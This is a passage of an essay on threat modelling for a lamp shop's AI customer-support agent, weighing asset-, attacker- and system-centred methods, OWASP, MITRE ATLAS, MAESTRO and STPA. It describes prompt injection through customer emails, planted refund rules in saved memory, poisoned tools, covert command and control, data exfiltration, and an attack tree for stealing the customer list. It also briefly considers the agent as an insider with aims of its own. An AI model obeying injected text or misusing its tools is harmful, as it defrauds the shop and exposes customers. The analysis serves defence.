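The analyst then asks who can write to the memory. Anyone can do so indirectly, because each summary draws on what the customer wrote. A fraudster could complain about a cheap lamp and add that the shop refunds breakages without asking for a photograph. If the agent copies that claim into its summary, it may retrieve the claim weeks later and treat it as shop policy. In an almost identical OWASP scenario, an attacker plants false refund policies in memory that several customer-service agents share, and the other agents begin to follow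 them.

The shop would have trouble noticing. The fraudster's later emails could be ordinary complaints, so a filter that checks for hidden instructions would find none. Honest customers would also receive refunds without sending photographs, which would make the fraudster harder to pick out. Caps on refunds would limit the loss but wouldn't help the shop find the false rule.

OWASP's remedies include recording where each memory came from, keeping different users' memories apart, and saving snapshots so the owner can restore an earlier state. The shop might manage with a simpler remedy, which is to have the software save only fixed fields, such as the order number and the amount refunded, so that it can't store a customer's sentence.

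An asset-centric analyst could have found this weakness too. The Intel researchers count earlier conversation among a model's inputs, and saved summaries are similar. But a list drawn from access rules leaves out memory, and someone who has just finished such a list has little reason to add it. If the shop starts with OWASP's question, memory is in the inventory from the beginning. The analyst still needs the refund limits from the inventory to work out what a false rule would cost.

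### Misplaced trust

OWASP's question about people is whether the AI needs human engagement to achieve its goals or function effectively. The shop could reasonably answer no, because its agent replies to customers and pays small refunds by itself. The analyst would then skip the threats that involve human trust. It's safer to ask who acts on what the agent writes. Customers do, and so does the employee who handles claims above €200, which the agent can't pay and passes on with a note.

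Suppose the employee reads the note but not the customer's email. A fraudster claims €600 for a damaged table and includes a hidden instruction to record that the photographs match the order. The agent writes this in its note, and the employee pays. Sotiropoulos gives a similar example, in which a poisoned memory corrupts an assistant's policy check. The assistant reports that a supplier's payment has met all policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

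All the access rules have worked. The payment system would have blocked the agent from issuing a €600 refund, but the employee has a higher limit, and the fraudster exploited that limit through her. Narrowing the agent's refund permission wouldn't help, and might even send her more claims. The shop should show her the original email and photographs beside the agent's note. It should also monitor how many claims she reviews, since OWASP lists a related threat in which an attacker overwhelms human reviewers until they approve requests without proper scrutiny.

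Customers are harder to protect, because a poisoned memory can harm them even if the agent may reply only to the address each message came from. If a saved summary contains a planted claim that customers must confirm their bank details on a certain web page, the agent may include the link in its replies to people who wrote in good faith and trust the shop's address. OWASP suggests limiting the agent's ability to include links, and the shop's mail system could enforce that limit regardless of what the model writes.

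### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's catalogue goes into more detail about how attackers work. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's aims, from techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics. Reconnaissance, resource development and AI attack staging are mostly preparation, while AI model access and initial access are about getting in. An attacker who has got in may pursue any of nine others:

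- execution (running malicious code);
- persistence (keeping a foothold);
- privilege escalation;
- defence evasion;
- credential access;
- discovery (exploring the surroundings);
- lateral movement (reaching other systems);
- collection;
- command and control (sending orders to compromised systems).

The remaining two are exfiltration, the theft of data, and impact, which includes damage and disruption.

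Several MITRE techniques apply directly to the support agent. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers false material in an agent's memory and in an ongoing message thread. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the attacker plants content where one of the agent's tools will retrieve it, and may tailor it so that common queries bring it up. At the shop, this could be a supplier's text that an employee has pasted into a wiki page. In *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an attacker uses the agent's tools to gain privileges the attacker lacks. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on agent techniques, explains how an attacker can then get data out by hiding it in a tool's inputs, for example in an email or an updated customer record.

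MITRE dates each technique and rates its maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. In January 2026 it added the use of a victim's own AI agent for command and control, which it rates as demonstrated. An attacker could use the shop's agent this way because it can fetch any web page. Instructions injected through an email might make the agent check a certain page before answering each message, and whoever owns the page could then change the agent's orders every day without emailing the shop again.

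In tool poisoning, which MITRE added in March, the attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, change its code, or have it return misleading results. MITRE's example of changed code is a mail tool that sends the message as requested but also secretly copies in the attacker. MITRE rates this form as realized, citing a backdoor in a mail tool that a security company found in circulation.

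That example shows a problem with relying on permissions alone. If the shop sends its mail through such a tool, the inventory will correctly show that the agent may send mail. A rule inside the tool that allows replies only to the original sender won't help, because the attacker controls the tool. Training the model to resist injection won't help either, because the model is working as intended. The shop would need to check the tool's code, or enforce the rule in a mail system that the tool can't alter.

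### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's own framework, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), divides an agent's surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each. An analyst who knows which company or employee is responsible for each layer can send questions about its threats to the right person.

| Layer | What it covers | A possible problem at the shop |
|---|---|---|
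| 1. Foundation models | The AI model itself | The model follows instructions in a customer's email |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stores the agent draws on | A fraudster plants a false refund rule in the saved summaries |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits used to build agents | A library in the agent's software contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services it runs on | An intruder uses the shop's cloud account to mine cryptocurrency |
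| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and logs | The logs contain home addresses, and more people can read them than the database |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across the other layers, including AI security tools | An AI mail filter lets a hostile message through |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | A criminal runs a fake version of the support agent |

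A small shop could fix the problem with the logs in an hour once someone had mentioned it. But other parts of the framework would waste the shop's time. Huang lists 13 threats for the top layer alone, including manipulation of agents' prices and of marketplace ratings, and neither of these applies to a shop with one support agent. OWASP recognises MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but didn't follow it in its own catalogue, partly because formal methods can put newcomers off.

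### Guidance from five countries

In 2026 the cyber agencies of five countries issued joint guidance on agentic AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They divide the risks into five classes:

- *privilege*: the agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker assumes its identity;
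- *design and configuration*: the organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example with components that nobody has vetted;
- *behaviour*: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker manipulates it;
- *structural*: failures spread through connected agents, tools and outside components;
- *accountability*: nobody can establish what the agent did, or why.

One of their scenarios resembles the shop. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing what the component can access, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission checks made at startup, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.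 An inventory could list every permission correctly and still miss this weakness, unless it recorded when each system checks them.

The agencies support both starting points. They hold that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They want a trusted registry of agents, regularly reconciled with the agents actually running, and they advise denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. For planning a deployment, they recommend threat modelling with up-to-date catalogues, naming OWASP's work and ATLAS. They don't say whether the registry or the catalogue should come first.

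"Directly determine" is too strong for the false €600 claim, because the money moved through an employee's privileges. The phrase fits much better for refunds that the agent itself pays. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than most shops would like. Work that lets an agent read the whole customer database hardly fits that description.

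The agencies also admit that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may not fully capture some attacks unique to agents, because both concentrate on weaknesses in the models. OWASP's agentic list and the agent techniques in ATLAS fill part of this gap, though the agencies include the agentic list only as further reading. For harm that arises from how components interact, they recommend methods that model the whole system, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

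### Lag, chains and checklists

Catalogues lag behind new attacks, and MITRE has tried to shorten the delay. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a faster process for analysing new incidents. The latest phase of their project, which involved companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

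A catalogue can still be late to add a known threat. OWASP described attacks through misleading tool descriptions in December 2025. MITRE ATLAS added an entry for tool poisoning on 30 March 2026 and a sub-technique for poisoned descriptions on 31 July. A team that used only ATLAS might have waited seven months for the specific warning. Every addition also means reviewing each product again, which the Intel researchers hoped to avoid.

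The delay matters less when the catalogue's entries are broad. "Agent goal hijack" covers planted text in white type, in a photograph of a broken lamp, or in some form nobody has tried yet. An analyst who has worked through that entry is partly prepared for later versions of the attack. Broad wording can't help with kinds of failure nobody has recorded, so the shop has to rely on its caps for those.

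Separate entries may also lead an analyst to study each threat alone. The false link to a bank-details page does its damage only when an injected email, a poisoned memory and a trusting customer combine. Catalogue writers do consider such combinations. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain from goal hijack through tool misuse and cascading failures to people's misplaced trust. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an attacker chains a customer-service agent's tools to extract valuable records and email them out. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as sequences of techniques and looked for the chokepoints attackers depend on.

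These answers only partly meet the objection. A chain in a catalogue shows an analyst what to look for, but the shop's own chain exists because its software feeds old summaries into new replies, a fact no published list contains. The analyst still has to trace how information moves through this particular agent, using the catalogue for ideas about what might travel along each connection.

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS to help. This finding is based on the consultancy's experience and comes without figures. A team with a catalogue could still write "addressed" beside all ten entries and stop thinking, but it's plausible that a team with no names for threats would fill in its form with even less thought.

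A shared list can still produce false comfort. Microsoft matches OWASP's entries to features of its own products. For the ninth entry, human–agent trust exploitation, it offers controls that prevent leaks of sensitive data and detect risky or non-compliant interactions. Those may help when someone tricks a user into revealing information. The shop could then mark that entry as covered, but the controls would do little to stop the employee from trusting the agent's note that the photographs match and paying a false €600 claim.

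Tests are a better answer, because a team can't pass them by filling in a form. Promptfoo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* sets out the ten risks for users of its testing tool. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that lets testers choose which model to attack, and playbooks for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. The shop could rerun such a test whenever its supplier changed the model. It would have to design its own test for misplaced trust, perhaps by submitting 20 false claims for €600 and counting how many the employee paid.

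## The case for starting from the attacker

An analyst can't learn from a threat catalogue who would want to attack a particular system. An attack needs a person with an aim, enough skill and some way in. In *Here's Johnny*, Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues (2011) note that CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of one attack on servers as high. They object that the rating may mean nothing for a particular system, because an unskilled attacker may find the attack too difficult and a skilled one may have no interest in the system.

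Thinking about an attacker's aims can also reveal a risk that looks small in an inventory. A customer's home address is one record among thousands, but if she has left a violent partner and moved, it may be the most dangerous thing the shop holds for her. An analyst who asks who would want that address may think of the former partner, and then of what he already knows, perhaps including her email password. This changes the remedy, because restricting the agent to the sender's own record would stop a stranger but not a man who can sign in to her mailbox.

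Asking the same question also shortens the list of threats. A lamp shop has little that a foreign intelligence service wants, so the analyst can set aside the most expensive attacks and focus on refund fraudsters and people who sell customer data. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* describes the attacker-focused approach as studying the attacker's motive, means and entry points, and notes that penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's consent, also try to understand the attacker.

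### Lists and graphs

John Lambert of Microsoft made the best-known argument for the attacker's view in a 2015 post, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. Defenders keep lists of assets, sorted by priority or business function, while attackers get into one machine and look for whatever they can reach from there.

Lambert's example starts with a server that hundreds of employees log in to. An attacker who controls it can collect their credentials over time. Two of those employees are administrators on two other machines, where the attacker can collect the credentials of two more people, both administrators on the company's most valuable machine. A defender who ranked machines by value would probably have put the first server far down the list. Lambert's rule is that everything on the path needs as much protection as the machine at the end of it.

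Risk registers have the same weakness, according to a Microsoft post (2017), because defenders score each row separately. An attacker can combine a low risk on a web server with a low risk on a database server to reach high-risk data.

Lambert, though, wants defenders to draw the graph of their own network, not imagine anyone's personality. He thinks they have the advantage because they can know the whole network, while an attacker has to explore it piece by piece. That supports modelling the system at least as well as it supports profiling attackers. Considering the attacker adds a direction in which to read the graph, from a foothold towards a goal.

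### Profiles and cards

In the Persona non Grata method, the analyst invents a person who would misuse the system, describes their motives, skills and goals, and then examines the system from their point of view. In *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, Cleland-Huang (2014) starts from software that collects health and financial data, where the need for protection seems so obvious that many teams do only a cursory analysis and write generic security requirements.

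A profile for the shop might describe Leo, who makes part of his living from false refund claims. He has no technical training, but he belongs to an online group that swaps tricks, and he has four email accounts. He keeps each claim small and gives up on a shop after two refusals.

Leo will soon learn that nobody reviews refunds below €200, so he'll ask for €190 several times under different names. If a piece of injected text works, he'll share it with the group. The €200 cap hardly hinders him, but a daily limit on all refunds would, as would a check for several claims from one delivery address. Shevchenko and colleagues consider the method easy to adopt but say that few people use it and that it tends to find only certain types of threat.

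*The Security Cards*, a deck of 42 cards from the University of Washington, help a group find attackers it hasn't thought of. Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013) suggest that groups of three to five people read at least one card from each of four sets, rank the cards in each set by relevance and risk, and see whether attack scenarios or attacker profiles emerge. Three sets cover the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. The fourth covers human impact, and includes emotional wellbeing and relationships to broaden the analysis.

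For the shop, the cards for "desire or obsession", "inside knowledge" and "relationships" suggest the former partner. "Malice or revenge" with "inside capabilities" suggests an employee who has just been sacked. The deck also includes religion and "a future world", so some of the group's scenarios will have little relevance to the shop.

### An attack tree for the customer list

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced a way to work backwards from an attacker's goal. The goal is the root of the tree, and each branch is a way to reach it. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. Shostack's *Attack Trees* (2014) warns that outlines often leave readers unsure which lines an "and" joins, so in this tree "any of" and "all of" always refer to the lines indented directly beneath. The costs, which include the attacker's time, are invented.

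- Obtain the customer list (any of): €250
  - A. Make the agent send it (all of): €250
    - Get text into the agent's input (any of): €0
      - Email the shop: €0
      - Publish a page that the agent fetches: €20
    - Find wording that the model obeys: €200
    - Make the agent retrieve every customer's record: €50
    - Get the records out (any of): €0
      - In a reply: €0
      - In the address of a web page that the agent fetches: €10
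  - B. Query the database directly (all of): €5,300
    - Steal the database token: €5,000
    - Connect to the database from outside: €300
  - C. Get it from an employee (any of): €400
    - Bribe someone: €3,000
    - Pose as the shop's accountant and ask: €400

The analyst assigns costs to the lowest lines first and works upwards with two rules:

cost of an OR node = cost of its cheapest branch

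cost of an AND node = sum of the costs of its branches

Branch A therefore costs 0 + 200 + 50 + 0 = €250, which is the cheapest way to the root. Suppose the shop restricts the database tool to the sender's own record. An attacker could still forge senders, but would first need every customer's email address, and those addresses are already most of the list. The third step of A is then practically impossible, which blocks the whole branch because an "all of" branch requires every step. The cheapest remaining attack is the false accountant, at €400. The shop has raised the attacker's cost by only €150, so its next job is to stop employees from sending out the list on request.

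Schneier applied the same reasoning to PGP, a program for encrypting email. An attacker could record what the victim typed much more easily than break the encryption, but users argued over whether the keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long.

The costs also depend on who is attacking. A former employee who kept a copy of the database token has already completed the first step of B, so that branch costs them only €300, less than posing as the accountant. The shop should change the token whenever someone with access to it leaves. Schneier makes the general point by comparing organised criminals, who may pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, with bored graduate students, who usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

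An attack tree contains only the attacks its makers thought of. Schneier advises having someone else add to it, possibly over several months, and Shostack suggests checking it against STRIDE or a library of attacks. Shevchenko and colleagues find attack trees useful only to people who already understand the system and its security well. A shop owner who had never heard of prompt injection would leave out branch A, the cheapest of the three, and would need a catalogue of attacks to find it.

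### PASTA's seven stages

The Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis (PASTA), which Tony UcedaVélez developed in 2012, fits attack trees into a longer procedure. At the shop, its seven stages might go like this:

1. *Define objectives*: the shop decides how much it values quick replies and estimates what a leak would cost the business.
2. *Define the technical scope*: it records the software and outside services the agent depends on.
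3. *Decompose the application*: it draws the data flows, entry points and trust boundaries.
4. *Analyse threats*: it studies its own security records and reports of recent attacks to find likely scenarios.
5. *Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses*: it finds that the model may obey text in an email.
6. *Model attacks*: it builds trees like the one for the customer list.
7. *Analyse risk and impact*: it estimates the losses, chooses remedies and works out what risk remains.

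Shevchenko and colleagues say that PASTA has an attacker-centric perspective and an asset-centric output. Slides from a 2012 OWASP conference call it a risk-based or asset-based approach. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* says that it connects other frameworks, with business impact analysis at the start and MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods at the fourth stage. PASTA is therefore a poor example of starting from the attacker. The team completes three stages before it studies any threats, which suggests that attackers are easier to analyse once the team knows what they would be attacking. The process is also laborious, probably too much so for an organisation with one agent.

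### Anyone who can send an email

Attacker profiles narrow the search most when an attack requires rare skill or access. An attack on the support agent may require neither, because anyone can email it and the hostile text may be a paragraph copied from a forum.

Shostack's *Attacker Lists* (2014) reproduces attacker profiles, sorted by motivation and skill, that Microsoft staff built from FBI data on cyber-attacks. The least skilled is a first-year computer science student who understands almost nothing about the attacks he launches and tries Windows attacks on Linux machines. Most of his attempts fail against an ordinary server. But an AI support agent accepts plain language, and a model that refuses one wording may accept the next, so his persistence could make up for much of what he doesn't know.

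Leo and the former partner still have different motives, and the shop needs different limits for each. But low costs also attract people with hardly any motive. Many people who wouldn't spend €250 to embarrass a lamp shop might paste in a sentence to see what happens.

### The agent as an insider

Some analysts treat the agent itself as a possible insider, much as a bank plans for a clerk who misuses legitimate access. OWASP's entry for rogue agents covers this case. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* proposes a design in which the model has no authority of its own. A separate program, the gateway, checks each tool request against the access rules and what the user asked for.

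The analyst can fill in most of an insider's profile from the inventory and the wiki, which show what the agent can do and find out, but the motive is harder to determine. Intel's list of attackers, which Shostack also reproduces, includes untrained, reckless and disgruntled employees and internal spies. An agent that misreads an order number resembles the untrained employee, and one that pursued an aim of its own would be closer to the spy. The same model might do both, and no analyst can establish its motives by asking it.

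The shop can use the ordinary precautions against insiders without settling the question. It can make sure that nobody approves a refund they requested themselves, and apply the same rule to the agent for large sums. The agent should have tighter limits than a clerk in the same job, for two reasons. A company relies partly on the threat of dismissal or prosecution to keep its clerks honest, and nobody knows how to give a model an equivalent reason. An agent can also repeat a harmful act in every reply it sends overnight. How often a model would act on its own aims is a separate question, which *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* puts out of scope.

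### Harm without an attacker

When the agent confuses two customers with the same surname, nobody has attacked the shop. The same is true if an employee sets the refund cap at €2,000 by mistake. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* lists nine "adversaries and failure sources", and six of them are attackers:

- a user who tries to get more access than the rules allow;
- someone who plants instructions in emails, files or web pages;
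- someone who writes misleading names or descriptions for tools;
- someone who reuses or alters the record that authorises a request;
- someone who wears out human reviewers with plausible requests;
- someone who exploits a tool that does more than it declares.

The other three are an integration that an attacker has compromised or that has too much access, an unintentional error by the model, and a mistake by the operator.

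Attacker lists have included such causes for years. OWASP's 2012 list, also in Shostack's collection, has entries for carelessness, floods and lightning. "Attacker" is the wrong word for these, and NIST's "threat source" fits better. The methods don't fit them well either. A profile needs a motive and an attack tree usually starts with somebody's goal, but nobody sets out to mix up two customers. An analyst can instead put the mix-up at the root of the tree and list its causes, which amounts to drawing NIST's asset/impact orientation as a tree.

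The gateway applies the same checks regardless of why the model attempts an action. If a user asks for a summary of some records, the model can't use the export tool, whether an injected instruction or its own confusion led it to try. In trials with real models, no unsafe action was completed, but the system accepted some unsafe requests as drafts, at rates of 9% to 27%.

Even so, the shop couldn't adopt this design without considering who might be writing to it. The gateway takes its authority from a trusted user's message and treats outside content as untrusted. That suits an office assistant whose owner asks it to summarise a stranger's document. At the shop, the stranger's email is both the request and the possible attack, so the shop would first have to decide what an unknown customer may ask for, which depends on who that customer might be.

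### Imagined and recorded attackers

Adam Shostack has argued for years that "think like an attacker" is bad advice for most people. In his blog post *Think Like An Attacker?*, he explains that most people don't know what matters to an attacker or how one approaches a problem, just as they couldn't think like a professional chef on request. They fill the gaps with their own assumptions. In another post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), he points out that US government analysts, with budgets in the billions, misjudged how divided Libya's tribes were. An employee with only a few hours for the task is unlikely to judge an anonymous fraudster more accurately.

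Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* grants that the approach works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, and advises anyone who starts from attackers to use a standard set of profiles. But standard sets have gaps too. In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, Shostack reports that all the groupings he had collected for his book left out children and other family members, including former partners. An analyst working from those lists could easily miss the man looking for a home address.

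Atzeni and colleagues accept that designers project stereotypes onto attackers, so they build attacker profiles from records. For webinos, a European project on web applications for phones, televisions and cars, they collected court judgments, pleas and sentences, and added material from OWASP and security experts. For each profile, they drew 20 to 50 short statements from this material, grouped them, and wrote down each trait as a claim with its evidence and a degree of certainty. One profile, "Irwin", is a developer who steals intellectual property. A colleague who doubts that Irwin has no respect for contracts can check the evidence for that claim.

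This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but court records describe only people who were caught. Atzeni and colleagues left out attackers backed by governments or organised crime because they lacked accurate information. There are probably few convictions for prompt injection to learn from. The shop has records of refund disputes from before it used an agent, which show how much people falsely claimed and when they gave up. It could base Leo's profile on those, but it would have no record to use for the former partner's unless he had already tried to get an address from an employee.

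There is little evidence from practice. For *Attacker-Centric Thinking in Security*, Moeckel (2020) interviewed 12 managers and executives in security, risk and fraud at one large European bank, where she also worked. They often based scenarios on past incidents and known criminal groups, but found attackers more useful for broad strategy than for identifying particular threats. One risk manager told her, "we don't care about who they are, but care about their tools/techniques". Knowing the attacker helped them judge how far an attack might go, and whether the bank should try to stop it or focus on limiting the damage. The shop has no intelligence team, so it can expect less from its attacker profiles than the bank does. It would do better using them to rank threats it has already found than to find new ones.

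## The case for starting from a model of the system

Adam Shostack thinks a team should begin by drawing the software it is working on. He advises against starting from assets, and he warns most people against thinking like an attacker. In his book chapter *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, he calls a focus on software "usually the most appropriate strategy".

### Shostack's objection to assets

Part of Shostack's objection is that people use "asset" for three different things. In *Assets, Again*, he explains that it can mean something you want to protect, something attackers want, or a stepping stone. The shop wants to protect its customers' trust in the support address, while a fraudster wants refunds and doesn't care about that trust. The database token is a stepping stone. If a team lists all three in one column, two people filling it in can be answering different questions.

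In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack also argues that no set of steps leads from a list of assets to a list of threats. An analyst who has written "customer database" still needs some other method to work out what could happen to it. At best, the list helps the team decide what to look for in a model of the system, so he asks why the team doesn't draw the model first. He agrees that assets help a team rank the threats it finds, but he doesn't see that as a reason to begin with them.

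These points are stronger objections to starting from a list of valuables than to starting from an inventory of permissions. "Customer database" doesn't suggest any particular event, whereas "may read any record and write to any address" comes close to describing one. The Intel method does include steps for getting from assets to threats, but they depend on a knowledge base of attacks. And a team with only an afternoon can use what it most wants to protect to decide where to look first.

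### The general ledger

Shostack's main example is a retail bank, where the asset is plainly money. Money actually moves between accounts in only one place, the general ledger, which often still runs on a mainframe. An asset-centric analyst would start with the ledger and ask what has access to it.

Nearly every system in a bank has access to the ledger. The website that shows customers their balances, the credit card systems and the transfers between banks all connect to it, often through several layers of controls. So do programs that should only read from it. A tax calculator, for instance, can often move money because the bank has to withhold certain taxes. The main exceptions are the desktops and laptops staff use for daily work. By the time the analyst has listed every system with access to the ledger, the list amounts to a model of the bank's software. It has also cost more than a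 model would have, because the team needed extra people to explain the business processes and an extra layer to show how money moves.

The example is convincing for a bank, but an agent's inventory works in the opposite direction. The bank's analyst starts from one asset and looks for everything that can touch it, which is most of the bank. The shop starts from one agent and lists the six things it can touch. The work grows only when the shop follows each item further, to the warehouse worker who trusts the support address or the outside server that receives a web request, and by then the shop has begun to draw a model too.

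### Data flow diagrams

Shostack's own first question is "what are we working on?" It keeps the job small, since a team that isn't working on the network doesn't have to ask about the network. The team then draws a data flow diagram. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes its four kinds of element:

- external entities, which are people and systems outside the team's control;
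- processes, which are running code;
- data stores, such as files and databases;
- data flows, the arrows that connect the rest.

Microsoft chose data flow diagrams because they are easy to understand and many attacks on software involve the flow of data. It added trust boundaries, which are dotted lines between parts that operate with different privileges. A typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, and the team checks each one for the STRIDE threats that usually affect its kind.

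The shop's diagram would have the agent in the middle. Leaving aside the agent's queries to the shop's own systems, it would show ten flows:

| From | To | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Agent | Yes: anyone can write one |
| Web page | Agent | Yes: its owner controls the text |
| Wiki page | Agent | Only if it contains text from outside |
| Customer record | Agent | Partly: customers fill in some fields |
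| Saved summary | Agent | Yes, if it repeats a customer's words |
| Agent | Recipient of a reply | Yes: the recipient is outside the shop |
| Agent | Payment provider | Yes: the provider can move money |
| Agent | Web server | Yes: the address requested can contain data |
| Agent | Saved summary | No |
| Agent | Employee, in a note on a large claim | Yes: the employee can pay more than the agent |

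The fraudster with the damaged table got his €600 through the note to the employee, which isn't among the agent's permissions. Whoever draws the diagram also has to ask where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, every customer record the agent reads leaves the shop, which the list of six permissions doesn't show.

Everything the agent reads joins the same input, so any of the five incoming flows can affect any of the five outgoing ones, which makes 25 paths. The leaked address follows the path from a customer record to a reply, and the false refund follows the path from an email to the payment provider. Most of the other paths are harmless or necessary, but an analyst can check all 25 in a morning.

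### Peterson's reply

Shostack wrote about the bank in response to Gunnar Peterson, who had reviewed his book. Peterson did not object to starting from software at a software company. At a financial institution, a supply chain or a healthcare company, he found it easier to get people interested by looking at accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access. That approach also lets more of the organisation join in and makes it easier to connect the threats to their effect on the business.

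Shostack agrees about the business effect. He also accepts that a consultant to senior managers who don't know how their systems fit together may have to start by tracing where the money goes. He says the answer to the question in his title depends on who you are, and that people who know the software should start with it.

On that test, an organisation that deploys somebody else's agent belongs mostly on Peterson's side. The shop can't look inside the model, and it may not know how the product assembles the model's input or when it saves a summary. The supplier's developers know these things and can start from the software. The shop knows its own access rules, and it can still draw the agent as a single closed circle with arrows for the flows around it. Seven of the ten flows in the table follow directly from the six permissions. To find the other three, someone has to ask the supplier about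 memory and watch what happens to large claims.

Shostack's advice to leave some parts to other people also works less well here. *Assets, Again* suggests that a team could let the operations staff analyse the infrastructure and then assume it works. The shop can reasonably treat its payment provider this way, but it can't assume the model will ignore a stranger's instructions, because no supplier can promise that.

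### From losses to an unsafe refund

A data flow diagram shows where information goes, but little about who is supposed to keep the system safe or what they need to know to do it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the five countries' cyber agencies recommend, models those responsibilities and the information they require. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the theory behind STPA, and engineers use the method in aviation, rail and defence. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps, the first of which covers both losses and hazards.

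The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. The shop might list lost money, injury to a customer and the exposure of private information. STPA therefore starts from what people value, as NIST's asset/impact orientation does, but at this stage the STPA analyst must not mention any component or cause, because doing so could narrow the search too early.

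A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard here is that the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the shop must pay only refunds it owes. Leveson and Thomas suggest a second kind of constraint for when the first fails. Here, it would require the shop to notice a wrong refund and limit the loss.

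The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. Controllers send commands, which STPA calls control actions, to the levels below and receive feedback from them. Including a command in the diagram doesn't mean it will be obeyed. The head of customer service sets the refund rules and sees the monthly totals. Under her, the agent issues refunds and checks the customer database to see which orders the shop has already refunded. At the bottom, the payment provider moves the money.

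In the third step, the analyst asks of each control action how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

| How the action could be unsafe | The agent's refund command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A lamp arrives broken and the agent pays nothing |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The agent refunds an order while an earlier refund for it is pending |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the warehouse has confirmed a return |
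| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, since a refund is a single command |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the types. The analyst still has to think of the situations, such as a pending refund.

In the last step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Suppose the payment provider accepts refunds at once but reports them to the customer database overnight. At noon a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, and the agent refunds €35. By six the money hasn't reached her account, so she writes again. The agent finds no refund in the database and pays another €35. It also has no summary of the earlier exchange, because it saves summaries only when it closes a case, and this case is still open.

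The shop has paid twice because feedback on the first refund came too late, even though every part has worked as intended. The database shows what the provider has reported, the provider has carried out two valid requests below the €200 cap, and the agent has refunded damaged goods for which it could find no earlier refund.

An analyst using STPA also looks for ways a correct command could go wrong after it is sent. For example, the provider might pay but its confirmation might get lost, so the agent's software repeats the request. For security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could fake, alter or block a command or its feedback, or take advantage of a gap. If Leo noticed the overnight delay, he could write six times in one evening about the same €190 lamp and collect €1,140.

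The payment system could refuse a second refund for the same order, which would deal with the honest customer, the lost confirmation and Leo. An employee with an inventory might have thought of this rule while filling in the "limit" field. But that field already had a sensible limit of €200 per refund, and the inventory doesn't include when the database is updated with a payment.

### When no part fails

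Leveson and Thomas describe accidents of this sort. A rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Testing the device alone would have revealed no fault, but cars travelling by ferry moved with their engines off, so they disabled themselves and blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes a more damaging case from 2021. Google runs a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its quota. The program received a usage figure for one important service that was far too low, and it calculated a smaller quota as designed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The quota then fell,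 causing a significant outage. The wrong usage figure was a failure, but a message to the right engineer would have prevented the outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss criticize data flow models for this reason. A diagram with more than 100 nodes is overwhelming and usually incomplete or out of date, and it doesn't show that an interaction may be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. They find that engineers often understand the path of commands better than the path of feedback. The first complaint hardly applies to the shop, whose ten flows fit on one page, but its diagram wouldn't have revealed the overnight delay either.

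Inventories are especially poor at showing harm that results when an agent fails to act. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp gave off sparks. The agent refunds €35, apologises and closes the case, and the shop goes on selling the lamp. An inventory has no row for a warning the agent doesn't pass on. An STPA analyst who has included "refer a case to an employee" among the control actions has to ask what happens if the agent doesn't do it.

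### What analysts have found in AI agents

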